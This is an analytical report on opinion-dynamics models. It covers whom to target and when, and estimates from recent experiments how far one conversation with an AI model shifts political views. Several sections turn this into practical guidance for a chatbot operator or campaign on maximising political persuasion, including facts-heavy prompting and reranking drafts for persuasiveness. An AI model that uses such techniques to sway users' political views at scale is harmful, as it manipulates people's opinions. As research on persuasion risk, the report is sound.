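Comola, Rusinowska and Villeval (2024), in *Competing for Influence in Networks through Strategic Targeting*, tested how well people pick targets when they can see the whole network. They used a game from *Strategic Influence in Social Networks* (Grabisch, Mandel and colleagues, 2018). Two permanent influencers, one with opinion 1 and the other with opinion 0, each attach themselves to one person. Each wants the final average opinion to be as close as possible to their own.

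The best target depends on the opponent's strength. Suppose the opponent targets the centre of a five-person star. If both sides have equal weight, the player gets a final average of 0.5 by also targeting the centre and 0.4 by targeting an outer person. If the opponent has five times the player's weight, the player gets 0.167 at the centre and 0.182 with an outer person (own calculation). The centre then gives the opponent five times as much attention as the player, while an outer person listens to only one other person and gives the player half their attention.

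In the experiment, 423 participants, mostly students in Lyon, each made 40 choices on networks of five simulated people, arranged as a line, a kite, a star or a butterfly. A computer played the opponent and revealed its target first. The opponent's weight varied from one to five times the player's. Participants in the main version chose a best target 70% of the time. They did better when the opponent targeted someone at the edge of the network (76%) than when it targeted the centre (65%). The centre is always the right reply to an opponent at the edge.

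When participants chose wrongly, they tended to choose the central person. With the other measured features held equal, being central multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 3.3, slightly more than the 3.2 for being a best target (own calculation from the regression coefficients). The tendency persisted when Comola and colleagues redrew the networks so that the central person no longer appeared in the middle of the screen. Participants who wrongly chose the central person earned an average of 520 points out of a possible 600.

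The same habit of contacting central people would often work well for a lone temporary influencer, since they often have the most influence and no opponent can make them a bad choice. Even for rivals who act over many rounds, *Dynamic competition over social networks* (Mandel and Venel, 2020) describes an equilibrium based on eigenvector centrality, the same measure as social influence, when each side can move people only slightly.

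Participants also preferred people who already leaned their way, a habit that would serve such an influencer badly. Starting opinions made no difference to the result of the game, but they matter to a temporary influencer if the first contact comes before people agree. The contact then moves the final opinion by s_i λ times the person's remaining gap to the influencer's position, so someone who would otherwise be at 0.25 is worth three times as much as someone equally influential at 0.75 (own calculation). Vohra (2025), in *Strategic Influencers and the Shaping of Beliefs*, likewise finds that an influencer without competitors prefers central people and people biased against it. The advantage of contacting opponents disappears if they give the message much less weight than supporters do.

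### What the rule requires in practice

To apply the rule, an influencer has to know who listens to whom and how much weight they give each person. Hunter and Zaman had unusually good data, including 18.5 million follower links for the Brexit network alone and everyone's posting rate, which they used as a proxy for the weights. But a follower link shows only that one person may see another's posts, and follower data leave out conversations at home or at work.

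An influencer who has no map of the network can ask randomly chosen people to name one of their contacts, then approach the people named. In the star of 100, this raises the expected S of one approached person from 0.01 to about 0.495, because everyone except the centre names the centre. In the ring, the expected S stays the same because everyone has the same influence (own calculation).

The influencer also needs access to the people it has identified, and they have to be willing to listen. When λ differs between people, the ranking should use s_i λ_i instead of s_i. *A Game of Influence on Opinion Formation* (2025) similarly defines a target's attractiveness by both their openness to outside information and their position in the network. People who are less open to others have more influence, so the most influential people may also be harder for the influencer to persuade. If someone becomes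 half as open both to others and to the influencer, the two effects cancel and their rank stays the same (own calculation). The ranking should also account for cost. If a prominent person has 50 times the average influence but costs 100 times as much to persuade as an ordinary person, the money is better spent on ordinary people.

A chatbot's operator has much less choice, because users select themselves. Its coverage, S, is the combined influence of its users. Suppose a tenth of the population uses the chatbot. S is 0.1 if the users have average influence, 0.05 if they have half the average, and 0.15 if they have one and a half times the average. With λ = 0.1, one contact with each user moves the final opinion by 0.01, 0.005 or 0.015 (own calculation). The operator could still limit the persuasion to its most influential users, but in this model that would only reduce the effect, because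 no user's influence is negative and so none lowers S. When another conversation costs almost nothing, the operator gains most by trying to persuade every user.

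## When to contact them

The results so far assume that the influencer waits for everyone to agree before each new contact. An influencer with little time may have to contact people in consecutive rounds instead. Zhuang and colleagues simulated both schedules, and a third in which the influencer takes part in randomly chosen rounds.

Waiting for agreement gave the influencer the largest average share of the final opinion, random rounds gave almost as much, and consecutive rounds from the start gave the least. This order held in all three sets of simulations. One set varied the number of contacts from 0 to 45, and the other two varied coverage or intensity from 0 to 0.9. The difference in share between schedules was larger when intensity was high and smaller when coverage was high. Each set included 1,000 simulations of every combination of settings, with 100 people and 3,000 rounds in each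 simulation.

Zhuang and colleagues don't say how they drew the interaction matrices, though the size of the differences between the schedules depends on this. If all 100 people spread their attention evenly over the whole group, one round of conversation would bring them to complete agreement, and all three schedules would give the same result (own calculation). The simulated networks must have taken longer than that to agree, but readers can't tell from the paper how much longer. The strong result for random rounds is less surprising, because 45 rounds picked from 3,000 are about 67 rounds apart on average, which gives many networks of 100 people enough time to come close to agreement.

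### Two contacts with the same person

The effect of timing is easiest to see when an influencer contacts one person, i, twice, r rounds apart. Everyone starts at 0, and the first contact moves i's opinion to λ. Just before the second contact takes effect, i's opinion is λ(Tʳ)_ii, where (Tʳ)_ii is the weight i's current opinion gives to i's own opinion from r rounds earlier. This weight includes both what i kept and what friends adopted and passed back.

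The second contact closes a fraction λ of the gap that is left, which is 1 − λ(Tʳ)_ii. Conversation doesn't change the average weighted by social influence, so the two shifts simply add up:

I = λs_i + λs_i(1 − λ(Tʳ)_ii) = 2λs_i − λ²s_i(Tʳ)_ii.

Zhuang and colleagues derive a more general version of this expression, for any group of contacted people.

Only the last term, the loss from contacting someone who is already partly persuaded, depends on the timing. If the influencer waits long enough, (Tʳ)_ii approaches s_i, and the formula gives the same result as Theorem 1. A long pause is therefore better than a short one if (Tʳ)_ii, the weight of person i's earlier opinion in their current one, is still above s_i after the short pause.

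The table shows the formula's results for the chain of three people and for a triangle in which each person splits all their weight equally between the other two (own calculation).

| Rounds from first to second contact | End of the chain, λ = 0.4 | Middle of the chain, λ = 0.4 | Triangle, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.360 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.360 | 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.360 | 0.370 |
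| 4 | 0.189 | 0.360 | 0.355 |
| After agreement | 0.190 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

The person at the end of the chain keeps half of the new opinion after one round but only a quarter in the end, so it helps to wait before contacting them. Timing makes no difference for the person in the middle, whose opinion reaches its final value of 0.2 after one round.

In the triangle, waiting makes a second contact less effective. The contacted person drops the new opinion at once and adopts the average of the other two, who are still at 0. A second contact in the next round can therefore move that person the full distance again. One round later, the other two have already pulled the person halfway to the new opinion, so a second contact has the least effect then. The advice of Zhuang and colleagues to wait for agreement is a good rule for the networks they simulated, but it doesn't hold for every network.

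Real groups are probably more like the chain, since most people give their own current opinion some weight. A longer pause between two contacts with the same person never hurts the campaign if ties are mutual and everyone gives at least half their weight to their own opinion and splits the rest equally among the people they listen to. This is because (Tʳ)_ii never rises as r grows in such a network (own calculation).

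### How much a bad schedule can cost

Suppose the influencer contacts the same people k times, with combined influence S. Whatever the schedule and the network, its share of the final opinion lies between

S(1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ) and kλS

The upper and lower limits are my own calculation. Reaching the upper limit would require every contact to start from the full gap. After j contacts, nobody's opinion can be beyond 1 − (1 − λ)ʲ, so even the person who has moved furthest starts the next contact with a gap of at least (1 − λ)ʲ. Adding up the smallest possible shifts from these gaps gives the lower limit.

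The two limits are close if each contact has a small effect. With λ = 0.01 and ten contacts, they are 0.0956 S and 0.1 S, so the worst schedule achieves at least 95% of what the best one does. An influencer whose contacts are this weak therefore loses little by making them all in consecutive rounds.

With strong contacts and a divided network, timing can matter a great deal. In an example with two towns of equal size, everyone puts 99% of their weight on their own town, spread evenly over its residents, and 1% on the other town. The influencer contacts everyone in the first town ten times, with λ = 0.4. If the contacts come in ten consecutive rounds, both towns eventually settle at 0.53. If the influencer waits for the towns to agree before each new contact, they settle at 0.89 (own calculation). After ten consecutive contacts, the first town is at 0.98 and the second only at 0.07, so the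 last few contacts had little effect because most people contacted already nearly agreed with the influencer.

Waiting takes a long time in these towns because the difference between them shrinks by only 2% a round. It takes 149 rounds to shrink to a twentieth of its original size, so nine such pauses take more than 1,300 rounds. The influencer would speak in only ten of those rounds, but its window would have to stay open throughout. A short window therefore reduces the effect here from 0.89 to 0.53.

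### When everyone is contacted

If the influencer contacts everybody with the same λ, the timing makes no difference. In a round with a contact, people average their opinions and then all close the same fraction λ of their gap. Averaging the gaps and then multiplying them all by 1 − λ gives the same result as multiplying first and then averaging. Zhuang and colleagues prove the result by swapping a round with a contact and a neighbouring round without one, showing that the opinions after both rounds are unchanged, and repeating the swap until the contacts are in the desired rounds.

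The earlier formula for I therefore holds for any schedule, with S = 1:

I = 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ.

Two contacts with λ = 0.4 bring any group to 0.64. The argument doesn't depend on the values in T, so the result also holds if people change whom they listen to along the way. The group doesn't have to reach agreement either. On any date after the last contact, each person's gap is (1 − λ)ᵏ times what it would have been without the influencer (own calculation).

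The result requires the same intensity for everyone. Suppose λ is 0.8 for person 1 in the chain and 0.2 for the other two, and the influencer contacts all three twice. Two consecutive contacts bring the group to 0.555, while waiting for the group to agree before the second contact brings it to 0.578 (own calculation). Waiting helps because person 1 is easily persuaded and has little distance left to move right after the first contact.

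### When to make a single contact

When people start with different opinions, the timing of even a single contact can matter, because the gap between the contacted person's opinion and the one the influencer promotes changes as people talk. *A Game of Influence on Opinion Formation* studies this timing for an influencer who cares only about where opinions end up. It gives conditions under which the best contact is in the first period, and an example in which no best contact exists.

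A two-person example shows how that can happen (own calculation). Person A puts a weight of 0.9 on their own opinion and 0.1 on B's, while B puts 0.6 on their own and 0.4 on A's. A then has 0.8 of the social influence. A starts at 0.5 and B at 0, and without an influencer they would settle at 0.4. A's opinion falls towards 0.4 but never reaches it, so the gap between A's opinion and the influencer's grows a little every round. With λ = 0.4, contacting A in the first round raises the final opinion by 0.176, contacting A in the second raises it by 0.184, and the increase approaches 0.192 as the contact is made later. Contacting B never raises it by more than 0.08, so the influencer can always do slightly better by waiting another round to contact A.

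In practice, waiting a few rounds gets nearly all of the benefit. If the most influential people start out opposed to the influencer and their friends are more favourable, the gap between their opinions and the influencer's shrinks over time, so it is better to contact them at once.

### Contacts before a deadline

An election changes the problem, because only people's opinions on election day count. The influencer then needs a high plain average on that date. (A real election depends on how many people are on each side, which an average doesn't show exactly.)

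Suppose a contact shifts person i's opinion by δ, with r rounds left before the deadline. At the deadline, the shift has raised the opinion of each person j by (Tʳ)_ji δ. The average opinion has therefore risen by

δ × (sum of column i of Tʳ) ÷ n.

The column sum is the total change in everyone's opinions for each unit by which the contact moves person i's opinion. With no rounds left, it is 1 for everyone. As the number of remaining rounds r grows, it approaches n·s_i, which is person i's influence divided by the average influence.

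With one round left, the column sums in the chain are already at their final values of 1.5 for the middle person and 0.75 for each end person. The influencer should therefore contact the middle person before the last round and an end person in the last round. Suppose it can contact persons 1 and 2 once each, with λ = 0.4. If it contacts person 2, in the middle, early and person 1 in the last round, the average opinion at the deadline is 0.307. In the opposite order, it is only 0.22. If people go on talking afterwards, the average ends at 0.28 in both cases (own calculation), so the better order gains votes at the deadline even though later conversation partly reverses the shift in opinion.

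If the influencer can contact only person 1, but twice, the best schedule is one early contact and one in the last round. The average opinion is then 0.22 at the deadline and later settles at 0.19. With contacts in the last two rounds, the average is 0.207 at the deadline and later settles at 0.18. If both contacts come early and the influencer waits for the group to reach agreement after each, the average is 0.19 at the deadline and stays there (own calculation).

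A person can have great long-run influence and still be a poor choice before a deadline. In the line where everyone listens mostly to the person before them, the first person has about 89% of the long-run influence, but a change in their opinion spreads only one place along the line per round. If the influencer contacts them with ten rounds left, the change can reach at most eleven people, including the first person. In a line of 1,000, the column sum is at most 11, compared with about 890 in the long run (own calculation). When the deadline is near, the influencer needs to contact people whom many others listen to directly.

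A campaign has another reason to start early if people are anchored to their starting biases and it can move those anchors. *Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network* divides a campaign before an election into two phases, and the opinions people hold after the first phase become their starting biases in the second. In its simulations, the more weight people put on their starting biases, the more of the budget should go into the first phase. Early contacts lose value if people instead drift back to their old views before the deadline.

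### Which targets suit a short horizon

The best-known results on deadlines come from the voter model, in which each person holds one of two opinions and occasionally copies that of a randomly chosen contact. This model is closely related to the DeGroot model because each person's probability of holding a given opinion moves towards their contacts' average probability, so the expected vote share follows an averaging rule.

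Brede, Restocchi and Stein (2018), in *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics*, let an influencer choose ten people out of 100 and stay linked to them until a deadline. A passive rival was linked to ten people chosen at random. In the networks, many people had few contacts and a few hubs had many. Each person updated their opinion about once per unit of time. When the deadline was 1 unit away, the best targets were the people with the fewest contacts. With a deadline of 5 units, the best targets were people with an intermediate number of contacts, and with 30 units they were almost exclusively hubs.

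Targeting mattered less when time was short. With a deadline after 1 unit of time, the best choice of people gained at most 5% over a random one. The lists that were best after 1 or 5 units also led to fewer votes in the long run. For intermediate deadlines, choosing people who started on the other side helped, which fits the earlier result that an opponent has further to move.

Brede and colleagues use a star network, in which one central person is linked to k outer people, to explain the change of targets. In their model, the influencer counts as one more contact, so someone with 99 contacts copies the influencer in only one update out of 100. If the influencer is linked only to the centre and everyone starts out opposed to it, its expected share of the votes after time t is roughly 1 − e^(−t/2k). With 99 outer people, that share reaches half after about 137 units of time (own calculation).

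The result therefore depends on how much weight a hub gives the influencer. The next table shows how much one contact raises the average opinion at the deadline in the star of 100, where everyone starts at 0 and gives half their weight to their own opinion. In the first two rows, the centre and the outer people give the influencer the same weight. In the last two, they treat the influencer as one more neighbour (own calculation).

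| Person contacted | λ | Contact in the last round | Contact at least one round earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| Outer person | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Centre | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Outer person | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

If λ is the same for everyone, the centre is never a worse choice than an outer person, and with one round to spare it is 99 times as good. If the influencer is just one more contact, an outer person is 50 times as good in the last round, but the centre is only twice as good before that. An influencer that wants to use the rule for short horizons needs to know whether well-connected people give it less attention. A commentator who hears from thousands of people might give it less, while someone in a long private conversation might not.

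### Early or late in the voter model

Political campaigns usually advertise most heavily just before the vote. *Influencing Opinions of Heterogeneous Populations over Finite Time Horizons* (Saxena, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) examines whether this is always the best schedule. In its variant of the voter model, everyone can hear everyone else. The influencer can act for only a fixed fraction of the time before the deadline, and wants as many people as possible to say "yes" at the end.

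One model includes three kinds of people. Strong-willed people change their minds with fixed probabilities, whatever others think. Conformists are more likely to change their minds when more people disagree with them, and rebels are less likely to change theirs. If most people are strong-willed or rebels, the influencer should act at the end, because people then have less time to change back. With conformists, acting at the beginning can be better, but only if people who say "yes" are less likely to change their minds than people who say "no".

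*Influencing Opinion Dynamics in Networks with Limited Interaction* (Gupta, Moharir and Sahasrabudhe, 2020) gives an exact rule for populations made up only of conformists. Let p be the rate at which people leave "yes" when others disagree, and q the rate at which they leave "no". The influencer should act early if p < q, late if p > q, and at any time if p = q.

Without an influencer, the odds of "yes" in this model (the "yes" share divided by the "no" share) change by a constant factor per unit of time. Suppose a fifth of the population says "yes" at first, and a brief campaign converts a fifth of those who say "no". The table shows the final share of "yes" in three cases (own calculation). Apart from the campaign's effect, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4 between the start and the deadline, stay the same, or fall by that factor.

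| Opinion people leave more easily | Campaign at the start | Campaign at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| "Yes" | 0.07 | 0.23 |

In the first case, early converts win over others, who then win over more. The DeGroot model corresponds to the middle row, where neither opinion is harder to leave than the other, so a campaign that reaches people at random gets the same result at any time. An influencer who wants to justify an early campaign by its cascading effect would need evidence that its opinion is harder to leave than the rival one. If the rival opinion is harder to leave, the same reasoning favors a campaign at the end.

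Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the rule holds when people hear only some of the others. They prove that it does if people consult a random sample of the population or if everyone has the same number of contacts. In simulations with 100 people, it also held on two common kinds of random network, one of which has hubs. It failed on a star network, where everyone else copies only the central person and the result depends heavily on whether the influencer is active when that person updates. If the central person says "no" throughout, for example, they gradually win back anyone the influencer converts early, so acting at the start is worse than acting later, whatever p and q are.

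### When every round counts

The influencers so far care about opinion on one date or in the long run. Li and Tan (2023), in *Dynamic Network Influence*, study an influencer who cares about opinion in every round, such as a government that wants people to accept a vaccine as soon as possible. They later study rivals, but start with a single influencer. In each round, the influencer sends everyone a message that shifts their opinion by an amount it chooses. The cost of a message grows with the square of this shift. The influencer also bears a loss that grows with the square of the distance between people's opinions and its target, and it gives later rounds less weight.

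Li and Tan show that the best message in each round is proportional to people's remaining distances from the target. In a symmetric network, where any two people give each other the same weight, the influencer sends its most extreme messages first and milder ones as people approach the target. The early messages cost more, but they reduce the loss in all later rounds.

They compare this plan with two simpler ones. A short-sighted influencer considers only the next round, and a one-shot influencer can send a message only at the start. In symmetric networks, the one-shot influencer sends the most extreme first message and the short-sighted one the mildest. The full plan has the best overall result, followed by the short-sighted plan, the one-shot message, and finally doing nothing.

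The next table shows an example I calculated from the paper's formulas. Everyone starts at a distance of 1 from the target, each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and a shift is penalized as much as a distance of the same size.

| Plan | First message | Second message | Total loss and cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 0.588 | 0.242 | 1.59 |
| Short-sighted | 0.474 | 0.249 | 1.63 |
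| One message only | 0.900 | none | 1.90 |
| No messages | none | none | 10.00 |

The short-sighted influencer does better than the one-shot influencer because costs rise with the square of the shift, so several moderate messages cost less than a single extreme one.

Li and Tan's result is consistent with the advice to wait between contacts. Their influencer starts with extreme messages because each round of delay leaves it worse off, whereas the influencer of Zhuang and colleagues is no worse off for waiting and has a fixed number of contacts of fixed strength. In the example, the one-shot influencer closes 90% of the distance to the target at once but then has to leave, so people remain a tenth of the original distance away for good. An influencer who can follow the full plan closes 83% with the first two messages, passes 90% with the third, and eventually brings everyone to the target.

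## How far one conversation with an AI moves a person

The examples so far used convenient values for the intensity λ, often 0.1 or 0.4. We can instead estimate λ from experiments that measure how far a single conversation with a language model moves people's opinions.

### How the experiments work

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposal on immigration. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk with a model instructed to argue for one side, and the others to a control group. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

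The control group shows how much people change their answers for reasons other than the conversation, such as having had longer to think. Suppose the people who talked to the AI move from 50 to 61 on a 100-point scale, while the control group moves from 50 to 51. The conversation then accounts for 10 of the 11 points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design with 19 models and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. More than 42,000 people in the UK took part (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, with about seven messages from each side. Afterwards, people who had talked to a persuasive model were on average 9.4 points closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

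### From a shift to an intensity

Since λ is the fraction of the distance to the influencer's opinion that one contact closes, the intensity of a conversation is

λ = shift ÷ starting distance from the advocated position.

Someone who starts at 50 and moves 10 points towards a position at 100 has covered a fifth of the distance, so λ = 0.2. If the same person had started at 80, a shift of 10 points would mean λ = 0.5.

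Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, report both starting opinions and shifts. In their first experiment, in August 2025, four models argued either that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state tuition at state colleges, or that the US federal minimum wage should not rise from $7.25 to $15. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5. On tuition, they started at an average of 2.83, which is 2.17 points from full agreement, and moved by 0.569 points, so λ = 0.26. On the minimum wage, they started at 4.15, which is 3.15 points from full disagreement, and moved by 0.519 points, so λ = 0.16 (own calculations). The shifts are almost equal, but the minimum-wage conversations closed a much smaller share of the distance.

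The 9.4-point shift reported by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a λ of 0.19 if people started at 50 on average, 0.16 if they started at 40, and 0.24 if they started at 60 (own calculation).

The conversion assumes that the model's position is at the end of the scale. If that position is instead a compromise at 75, someone who starts at 50 is only 25 points away, and a 10-point shift means λ = 0.4. The conversion also treats moves from 10 to 20 and from 80 to 90 as equal amounts of persuasion. Finally, it assumes that the second rating is the opinion people will express to their friends rather than a polite answer to the researchers.

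If a campaign contacts each person only once, λ isn't needed to calculate how far it moves the consensus. For example, if a conversation moves people of average influence by 10 points and the campaign reaches 1% of the population, the consensus moves by 0.1 points (own calculation). λ is needed to predict the effect on people with other starting opinions, or the effect of contacting the same people again.

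### Standard deviations and percentages of supporters

Many studies report shifts in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. Converting such a shift into λ requires both the starting distance and the size of a standard deviation on the answer scale. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a shift in both units. Participants moved by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 83.6% of a standard deviation. One standard deviation was therefore about 1.44 points, or 36% of the scale's length (own calculation).

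Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations. The equivalent shift in points depends on how widely opinions vary within the group. On a 100-point scale, it would be 13 points if the standard deviation were 36 points, and 9 if it were 25 (own calculation).

In the tuition experiment, the average opinion moved by 14% of the scale, while the share of people who supported the policy rose by 20 percentage points. The rise in support depends on how many people started close to the dividing line between supporters and non-supporters, so λ can't be calculated from it alone.

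### What makes a conversation more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared talking with an AI model to reading a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. The conversation moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than the message with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points (52%) further with GPT-4.5. For people who start at 50, the GPT-4o figures correspond to a λ of about 0.20 for the conversation and 0.14 for the message (own calculation).

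Earlier evidence that conversation has an advantage was weaker. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The later experiments were larger and could detect smaller differences, but they also used different models and topics.

In the 2025 experiments, differences in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its initial training, had a large effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, while ten times as much computing power in the initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points.

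Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least twelve drafts at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign without access to the largest models could therefore still reach a similar λ.

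Personalisation had a much smaller effect. Giving an AI model information about the person, such as their earlier answers, age or party, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. The most persuasive of eight instructions told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, but the claims were often less accurate when the model made more of them.

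The instruction to use facts doesn't help every model. Chen and colleagues tested the same instruction and found no overall advantage. In their second experiment, in November 2025, it raised the share of people persuaded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 percentage points but lowered it for GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Without the instruction, GPT-5 more often urged people to act outside the chat, and conversations with such appeals showed larger shifts. Chen and colleagues did not assign these appeals at random, so the appeals may not have caused the larger shifts.

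### Voters, debaters and canvassers

Voters may be easier to persuade about policy proposals than about candidates, whom they hear about constantly. During national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the leading candidates. In all three countries, the conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less, as Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. According to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result doesn't depend on hiding the purpose of the conversation.

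An AI can answer objections, which gives it an advantage over an advertisement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared AI with people, who can also answer them. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000 for the best performance.

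The next table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a conversation about a non-political topic. The values of λ are this report's own calculations and assume that people started at 50.

| Persuader | Shift in points | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 0.09 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 0.17 |
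| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 0.19 |
| AI | 13.9 | 0.28 |

λ for the AI would instead be 0.23 if people started at 40 and 0.35 if they started at 60 (own calculation).

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

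When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the speed and message length of the coached debaters, it lost its advantage and the two were equally persuasive. Normally, the AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

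This suggests that λ depends heavily on how much a person is willing to read. The participants were paid volunteers, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone who reads two short replies and closes the window gets far less information, so λ = 0.28 would probably overstate the effect.

The AI was also more persuasive when participants made a small decision with real money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence, even though the canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. Donations are behaviour and can't be placed on the model's opinion scale, but this result is some evidence that the opinion shifts were more than changes in survey answers.

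### Persuasion by phone

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a study reported in December 2026, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. Each agent had a randomly chosen male or female voice and followed the same instructions. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when arguing for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes.

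According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, the calls used GPT-4o, lasted two or three minutes and concerned either defence spending or aid to the poor. On average, they moved opinion towards the AI's position, and further on defence than on aid. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the two sides together can say about 450 words in three minutes. That is fewer words than in two of the AI's average written replies in the experiments with debaters (own calculation), so a value of λ from a text experiment may be too high for a phone campaign.

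### Whether λ is constant

Zhuang and colleagues assume the same λ for everyone the influencer contacts. The experiments show how far this is from the truth.

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some support to the proportional rule, by which people further from the advocated position move further. People who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. A constant λ would produce this difference if the people who disagreed started 1.6 times as far from the advocated position as the average participant (own calculation). With the advocated position at 100 and the average participant starting at 50, those who disagreed would have started at about 19.

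The debater experiments show a similar pattern. The AI's advantage over humans was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among people at the 75th. If AI and human persuaders each close a constant fraction of the gap to full agreement, the AI's advantage should shrink in proportion to that gap. The results fit this if, for example, the first group started at 30 and the second at 70 (own calculation).

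Starting distance doesn't fully explain how far people move. The shift also varies a great deal by topic, as the next table shows for the first experiment of Chen and colleagues (own calculation from their starting opinions and shifts).

| Persuader | λ, in-state tuition | λ, minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.17 |
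| Grok 4 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Campaign video | 0.19 | – |

In the table, λ differs more between topics than between models. Even the weakest model on tuition had a higher λ than the strongest on the minimum wage. But the models argued for a policy on one topic and against a policy on the other, so the difference could come from the topic, the direction of the argument, or both.

The second experiment did vary the direction, because each model argued against whatever view the participant already held. On tuition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of the policy by 0.963 points and supporters by 0.212. Opponents started at 1 or 2 on the scale and supporters at 4 or 5, so both groups were between 3 and 4 points from the position Claude argued for. λ was therefore at least 0.24 for opponents and at most 0.07 for supporters (own calculation), so no single λ for this topic would describe both groups.

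Chen and colleagues conclude that the models were better at arguing for a policy than against it, which is true of the share of people who changed sides but not of the average shift on the minimum wage. On that topic, all four models moved supporters further than opponents. Claude, for example, moved supporters by 0.704 points and opponents by 0.409. The estimates for opponents are less precise, and the two groups may differ in how easily they change their minds. A campaign would therefore need to measure λ for its own topic, direction and audience.

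People's beliefs about the AI also affect how far it moves them. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest version included facts about the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. ChatGPT then tried to change the participants' minds in three rounds of conversation.

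Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on the scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. Because the groups were alike at the start, the warning reduces λ by the same percentage. Everyone started between 2 and 4, so λ was between 0.30 and 0.60 without the warning and between 0.22 and 0.43 with it (own calculation). These values may be too high, since every group talked to the AI and some people might have changed their answers anyway, but the comparison between the groups doesn't have this problem.

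People who read the warning stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote and argued more. An opponent who can't reach voters with a rival chatbot could therefore still lower the influencer's λ with a short warning, although most of the effect would remain.

### An average of very different people

The same experiment shows that λ also varies greatly from person to person. Among people who strongly held the mistaken view and saw no warning, 34.4% gave it up completely after the conversation. If everyone had closed the same fraction of the gap, and that fraction were below 1, nobody would have reached the end of the scale. The coarse answer options make complete reversals look more common than they are, but the average clearly combines people who moved almost all the way with others who moved very little.

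The timing of contacts determines whether this matters for the network, as it did in the chain with unequal intensities. Suppose everyone has equal influence, half of them have λ = 0.4, and the other half can't be persuaded at all, for an average of 0.2. The influencer contacts everyone twice. If people talk until they agree before the second contact, the group ends at 0.36, as it would if everyone had λ = 0.2. If the second contact comes before anyone has talked, the group ends at 0.32 (own calculation). A measured average is therefore safe to use for a single contact or for widely spaced ones, but it overstates the effect of contacts in quick succession.

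### A second conversation

The formula for repeated contacts, I = 1 − (1 − Sλ)ᵏ, holds only if λ is the same in every conversation. Someone who starts at 50 with λ = 0.2 would then move 10 points in the first conversation, 8 in the second and 6.4 in the third.

None of the experiments described here measured whether repeated conversations about the same issue sustain or compound the effect of the first. Many people took part several times in the studies of AI and human persuaders, but within each study they discussed a different issue every time. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

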